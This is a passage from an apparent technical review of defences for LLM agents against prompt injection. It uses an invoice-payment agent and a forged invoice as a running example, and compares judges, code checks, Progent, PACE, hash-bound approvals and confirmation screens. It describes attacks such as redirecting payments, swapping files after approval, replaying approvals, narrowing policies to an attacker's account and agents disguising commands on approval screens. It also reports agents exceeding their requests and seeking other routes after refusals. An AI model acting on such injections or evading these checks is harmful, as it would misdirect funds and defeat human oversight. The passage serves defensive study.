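Ma and colleagues improved their judges by having another model read the full history and write down the expected value before the judges saw the proposed one. With this reference, the judges distinguished right from wrong values almost perfectly in the cut-off test. But no attacker took part, and if the only source is a forged invoice, the other model would probably write down the attacker's number.

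Code also did better than model judges in direct comparisons. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hard-coded checks matched human judgments on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a model judge matched them on 95. The code could inspect the finished file, whereas the judge had to find small mistakes in screenshots. Gurram's code measured a 22.0-point rise in errors after the changed tool calls, but a group of three model judges found a rise of only 2.5 points. Those judges had descriptions of the tasks instead of correct answers, which explains part of the difference. When the researchers turned off SPILLWAY's step for removing suspicious text, its judge approved a payment to the attacker's account after a request to pay a bill.

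Code can be wrong too, especially if a model writes it. Yu and colleagues had a model turn an airline's policy into rules, and their software had to repair or reject 37% of the proposed rules for structural faults. The model turned an instruction to identify customers before doing anything else into a rule that also blocked the tools for identifying them. But a developer can find and fix such a fault once, while a judge may decide differently when an email's wording changes.

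Judges are still useful for questions that code can't answer, such as whether an email thread contains a complaint about the goods. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives a sensible rule for combining judges with code, which is that a model can never overturn a rejection by code. SPILLWAY is more lenient and lets its judge restore some blocked calls, which helps an agent complete more tasks. For payments, though, a person should make any exceptions.

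### Repairs and retries

When a check fails, software can try to repair the value or have the model try again. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a system that repairs failed tool calls, up to a fixed limit, and checks each repaired call against the schema. This works for a missing field name or a misspelt option. But if `bank_account` has nine digits instead of eight, deleting one produces a number that passes the check but may belong to somebody else. For fields that affect safety, Li recommends stopping to ask for clarification instead of repairing the value automatically.

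Retries have a similar problem. In Verma's test, all 475 of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts failed, but after error messages and up to three retries, the model gave a valid answer in 451 cases. The loop stopped at the first answer that fitted the schema, whether or not its contents were right. If an invoice has no account number, a model made to retry in this way might invent one or take one from another part of the email.

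Each retry also gives an injection another chance. If an attack gets past a model-based check with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a $p = 5\%$ chance of success, four attempts give the attacker an 18.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Aljumaily and colleagues estimated the effect of repeated attempts from their runs with real models. On the smaller model, when the defense was a warning in the prompt, attacks succeeded 67% of the time with one attempt and 91% with ten. With the strictest monitor, the figures were 4% and 8%.

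A fixed rule always returns the same result for a given value, but its error message can help the model find a different value that passes. For example, if the message says that a supplier has no unpaid orders, the model could choose a supplier that has some. *Causality Laundering* describes a monitor that records each refused call and blocks later calls that depend on the refusal. The monitor also limits each tool to 100 calls per session, which would be far too many for payments.

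The invoice system can safely remove code-block marks or spaces and then run every check again. It could also allow one retry if the output isn't valid JSON, because nothing in it has yet reached a payment field. If a supplier, amount or account fails a check, the system should hold the invoice and show the clerk the original value and why it failed.

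## Authorising the final tool call

The invoice system checks each field of the handoff, but money moves only when the payment tool runs, and the privileged model writes that call after the checks. Suppose the agent handles two invoices in one conversation, one for $1,240 owed to Norwood Paper and one for $4,900 owed to a printing firm. A call that pays $4,900 to Norwood contains a real supplier, that supplier's registered account and the amount of a real unpaid order, but the company owes that amount to the printing firm. To catch the error, software has to compare the whole call with a single purchase order.

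If the clerk asked only which invoices were due, the agent is not authorised to pay any of them, even if the payment details are accurate. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. Agents also look for another way to complete an action after a call is refused, so software has to check every later call.

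### Time of check and time of use

A correct check can be out of date by the time the tool runs. Suppose Norwood's invoice arrives twice, and two copies of the agent process the emails at the same time. Both find the order unpaid, and both pay it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program acts on a condition that has changed since the program checked it.

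The company can prevent the double payment with a single database operation that marks the order "payment in progress" only if it is still unpaid. The operation succeeds for one copy of the agent and fails for the other, which then stops.

Agents are prone to this flaw because a model generates text between one tool call and the next. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined the 66 AgentDojo tasks that remained after they removed injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call read something, such as a calendar, that a later call assumed had not changed. They tried three defences:

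- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of affected plans only from 55 to 53.
- A monitor based on descriptions of the tools detected 25% of the flaws in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Merging two tools into one cut the average delay between the check and the action from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Together, the defences reduced the share of executed runs with a flaw from 12% to 8%, though it is unclear how the 12% relates to the much larger number of affected plans. Lilienthal and Hong counted opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, found only two papers on the problem, theirs and one showing that web pages can change between a browser agent's plan and its action.

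### Approving the exact bytes

An attacker can also change an action after it has been approved. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) presents a system designed to prevent this for agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate approves or refuses it, an executor runs approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate and the executor are ordinary software. The agent can submit a structured intent, which is a record containing an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and typed arguments, so that the gate doesn't have to interpret a shell command.

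In an early version, the gate's approval covered only the intent, so an agent could get a harmless file approved, replace its contents and then run it. In a live test, two of seven variants of this attack deleted a decoy file. Jing's fix uses a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. The gate records the file's hash when it approves the action, and the executor recomputes it before running the file. After the fix, none of the seven variants ran.

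Another version let an agent reuse an approval and blocked only 77.8% of replay attempts. It blocked all of them once the executor recorded each approval as used. A payment service needs both protections.

Jing tested the system on 313 cases. Attack success refers to 117 attempts to disguise a forbidden command, and the last column covers changed files, forged approvals and similar tricks:

| Setup | Attack success | Attacks on approvals blocked |
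|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | |
| Filter on the command's text | 43.6% | 2 of 27 |
| Full design without the executor's hash check | 30.8% | 19 of 31 |
| With the hash check | 30.8% | 28 of 31 |
| With the hash check and a sandbox | 7.7% | 28 of 31 |

The hash check did nothing against disguised commands, because it only confirms that the approved file is the one that runs. The last large drop came from the sandbox, an operating-system restriction on which files a program can change.

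The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox would behave. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The similar rates are misleading, because none of those five were among the five the model had predicted. One of the attacks that had an effect deleted a file on another drive, outside the area the sandbox was supposed to protect.

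The full system wrongly denied 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it allowed changes in a smaller area than the gate did. A company could create the same problem by setting a lower payment limit at its bank than in its agent software.

For comparison, Jing instructed three language models to require approval before anything dangerous and had them judge a sample of the cases. The models let through 89.8% to 100% of the disguised commands. These rates are inflated because Jing counted a request for confirmation as an approval, assuming that a compromised agent might approve its own request.

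### Progent's rules for tool calls

Jing's gate uses a fixed policy, but what an agent should be allowed to do usually depends on the task. In Progent, the system from Fei and colleagues' compaction tests, a language model writes the rules for each request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy as a list of rules, each of which names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that meet them. Ordinary software applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

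The agent may learn during a task that it needs another tool, so a model can propose a new policy after reading a tool's result. That result may contain an injection. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that the current policy $P$ allows, and let $P'$ be the proposed policy. A solver, which is software that decides questions of formal logic, checks whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Progent adopts a new policy automatically if it allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval, so the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval, even if an injection controls the model that proposes changes.

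This doesn't protect a payment if the first policy is too broad. Suppose the clerk doesn't name an account, so the first policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to any account. After the agent reads a forged invoice, the model proposes allowing payments only to the forger's account. The new policy allows a smaller set of calls, so Progent adopts it without human approval. The company could prevent this by forbidding payments to accounts outside the supplier register in one of Progent's permanent rules, which the task's policy can't override.

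On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed policy change to imitate a careless user, so the result doesn't depend on the solver's guarantee. The first policy, with no later changes, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval.

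Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the permissions a task needs. Such an attack could insert a false account number into a payment the clerk requested.

### An independent adaptive test

Attacks on detectors also had low success rates until Nasr and colleagues designed attacks against them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026). Their injection presented the harmful action as a necessary, already authorised step to try to get the policy-writing model to allow it.

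They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and to write the policies. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, combined them with every injection task, and ran the whole test three times. These are the average attack success rates:

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
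| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, probably more because of the attack itself than because of Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. An attacker who could choose between the two would use the standard attack on Slack and the adaptive one on banking, where it raised the number of successes, but only from about four to eight in 216 attempts.

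The test used a single handwritten attack template, so it provides very little evidence about stronger attackers. It also included no attacks designed to work entirely through permitted calls, which Progent is least able to stop. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks on the same model, so they don't show how Progent would perform on other tasks or models. The undefended agent resisted every attack in the workspace tasks, so those tasks provide no evidence about the defence.

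In this test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### PACE

Progent's rules apply to the values in a call, whatever their origin. PACE, a system from October 2026, also tracks where the values came from. (It is unrelated to PACT, which sets a required trust level for each argument.) *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewing a tool before installation can't replace checking each call. Its example is an email tool whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. Two versions share this code, but one's written instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, and the other's tell it to include a password. A reviewer who can't tell the instructions apart can't safely exempt either version from later checks.

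PACE handles each call as follows:

1. Software freezes the call by copying its arguments. If an argument refers to a file or record, the software notes the exact version. It refuses the call if it can't do this. Every later step uses the frozen copy.
2. The software compares each argument with the values the agent has already received, whose origins it has recorded. A match links the argument to its origin.
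3. It lists the call's effects, including the operation, the target and whether the result is lasting.
4. It derives the agent's permissions from the authenticated user's request and nothing else. Each permission limits the purpose, resource, arguments, budget and duration.
5. A path check looks for a recorded route from an untrusted or secret source to a harmful effect. A separate effect check tests whether the permissions cover everything the call would do.
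6. The software allows, restricts or blocks the call. It cancels the attempt if the relevant records have changed since the check.

If the clerk's request names Norwood's registered account, a payment to the forger's account fails the effect check because no permission covers it. A request to "pay whatever is due" would be too vague, since the software can't take the missing account from an email. The company's own software could add the list of unpaid orders and registered accounts to the clerk's request before the agent starts.

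### What Li and colleagues proved and what they tested

Li and colleagues describe two configurations. Their full guarantee covers PACE-C, but all their experiments used the less strict PACE-P:

| Situation | PACE-C (proved) | PACE-P (tested) |
|---|---|---|
| The path check blocks a call that the permissions cover | The call stays blocked | The call may run |
| Software repairs a call | Software checks the repaired call | The repaired call may run without another check |
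| A reversible, low-impact call lacks permission | Software blocks it | The call may run |

The theorem for PACE-C states that the call under review can't complete a recorded chain from a protected source to a harmful effect. It assumes that the tools' descriptions expose every link in the chain and that the software records each link in time. It excludes text that a model has rewritten without a recorded origin, so the path guarantee usually doesn't cover a free-text summary. The effect check could still refuse a payment based on the summary if the clerk's request didn't authorise that payment.

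The experiments also suggest why Li and colleagues tested the looser configuration. They ran 1,167 cases on Qwen-3.8-27B with different parts of PACE turned on. The table gives results for AgentDojo and for AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks:

| Checks | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
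| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Effect check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 36.7% |
| All of PACE-P | 0.0% | 67.2% | 33.3% |

The path check stops attacks mainly by blocking almost all calls. On AgentDyn, it marked some part of 5,842 of the 6,647 recorded calls for blocking, and the agent could finish tasks only because the effect check restored blocked calls. PACE-C never restores them, so an agent using it would probably complete very few of these tasks.

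In the main tests, Li and colleagues compared PACE-P with other defences on eight benchmarks and three models. They made 79 comparisons, each covering one kind of attack on one model. PACE-P had the lowest attack success rate in 62, tied for the lowest in 14, and did worse than another defence in three. On the full benchmarks, its task completion rate was at most 2.92 percentage points below an undefended agent's, a much smaller loss than on the AgentDyn cases above.

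Despite PACE-P's ranking, 30.8% of attacks in one set of injections still succeeded against it with GPT-5.6 Luna. The results for rival systems may depend on the test setup. On AgentDojo, attacks on CaMeL succeeded up to 36.1% of the time here, although CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in Garby and colleagues' banking test.

Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive search, with up to 50 attempts on each of 30 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 21 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE-P. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE-P could be as high as 11.4%, at the 95% confidence level. The search used one model, and every target was an action the user had not authorised, so it did not test whether an attacker could misuse a permission the user had granted, for example by getting a real bill paid too early.

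### A separate step with write access in GitHub

A check on tool calls is useless if the agent can bypass it. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs AI agents on code repositories, addresses this by not giving the agent permission to make changes. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an ordinary GitHub automation runs with the same level of trust by default. In that setting, an agent that obeyed an injected instruction could read login secrets or contact any server.

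GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes the alternative, in which the agent can read the repository but not change it. To open an issue (a report or task in the project's tracker), the agent writes a structured request. A separate job with permission to create issues validates the request and carries it out if the developer has enabled that action. The developer can also limit how many times each action may occur. This adds one job to each workflow.

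The invoice agent could work the same way, without bank credentials. It would submit a payment request to a small service that holds the credentials, repeats the checks and makes the transfer. The protection is optional in GitHub's service, because developers can still grant an agent direct write access.

A permitted action can still be unsafe even when the request is separated from the action. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. An injection in a public issue targeted an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments. Each permission was reasonable alone, but together they gave an attacker a way to publish private data. To prevent that, the job that posts the comment would also need to check where the comment's contents came from.

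### Who writes the confirmation screen

Many of these systems ask a person to decide when software can't. The person's answer is useful only if the screen describes the action that will run, but many coding agents write that description themselves. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which a compromised agent describes a dangerous command as harmless or adds so much text that the command scrolls out of view.

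In Weng's remedy, trusted software outside the agent intercepts the action and writes the description from it. The software then ties the person's approval to a hash of that action, as Jing's system does for files. The memory firewall used a simpler form of this rule by requiring a confirmation to name the same target as the call.

Describing computer commands reliably is difficult. Weng's prototype flagged 90.0% of 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary programs and gave no warning for the other 10.0%. It also labelled 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, which would overwhelm a user with prompts. Weng did not build the parts that would intercept every action and keep the agent from altering the screen, but assumed they were in place.

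A payment is much easier to describe, because it has only a few fields and each has a clear meaning. For the forged Norwood invoice, software could show the clerk this:

| Text on the screen | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|
| Pay Norwood Paper $1,240.00 | The frozen payment call |
| To account 20817736 | The frozen payment call, matched to the supplier register |
| The emailed invoice lists a different account: 55904471 | The email, marked as unverified |
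| Call Norwood on the number on file before paying | A fixed company rule |
| The company may be unable to recover this payment | The payment tool's description |

The software should not present the forger's explanation that Norwood has changed banks as a reason to approve. If the clerk needs to read it, the software can show it separately as a quotation from the email. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends the kind of warning in the last row, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

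### Approval fatigue

Even an accurate approval screen fails if people stop reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

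According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic got better evidence by showing people dangerous commands. Hyrax, a website that summarised the results, reports that they blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, so an independent test would be valuable.

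Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3% of the unrequested actions. Some of these were mild, such as telephoning an airport to confirm a flight. Without that call, the figure falls to about a third. The study didn't include an attacker trying to make the requests look legitimate.

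Yan also tested whether setting rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data helped people block unrequested actions. People who set rules blocked about 40% of these actions, compared with about 60% for people who were asked to approve each action. The people who set rules chose "ask me" instead of "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

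The invoice company should therefore write the rules itself and leave the clerk few decisions. When the account numbers differ, the software could release the payment only after the clerk records the result of the call to the supplier. An "approve" button would make it easy for the clerk to click through the warning.
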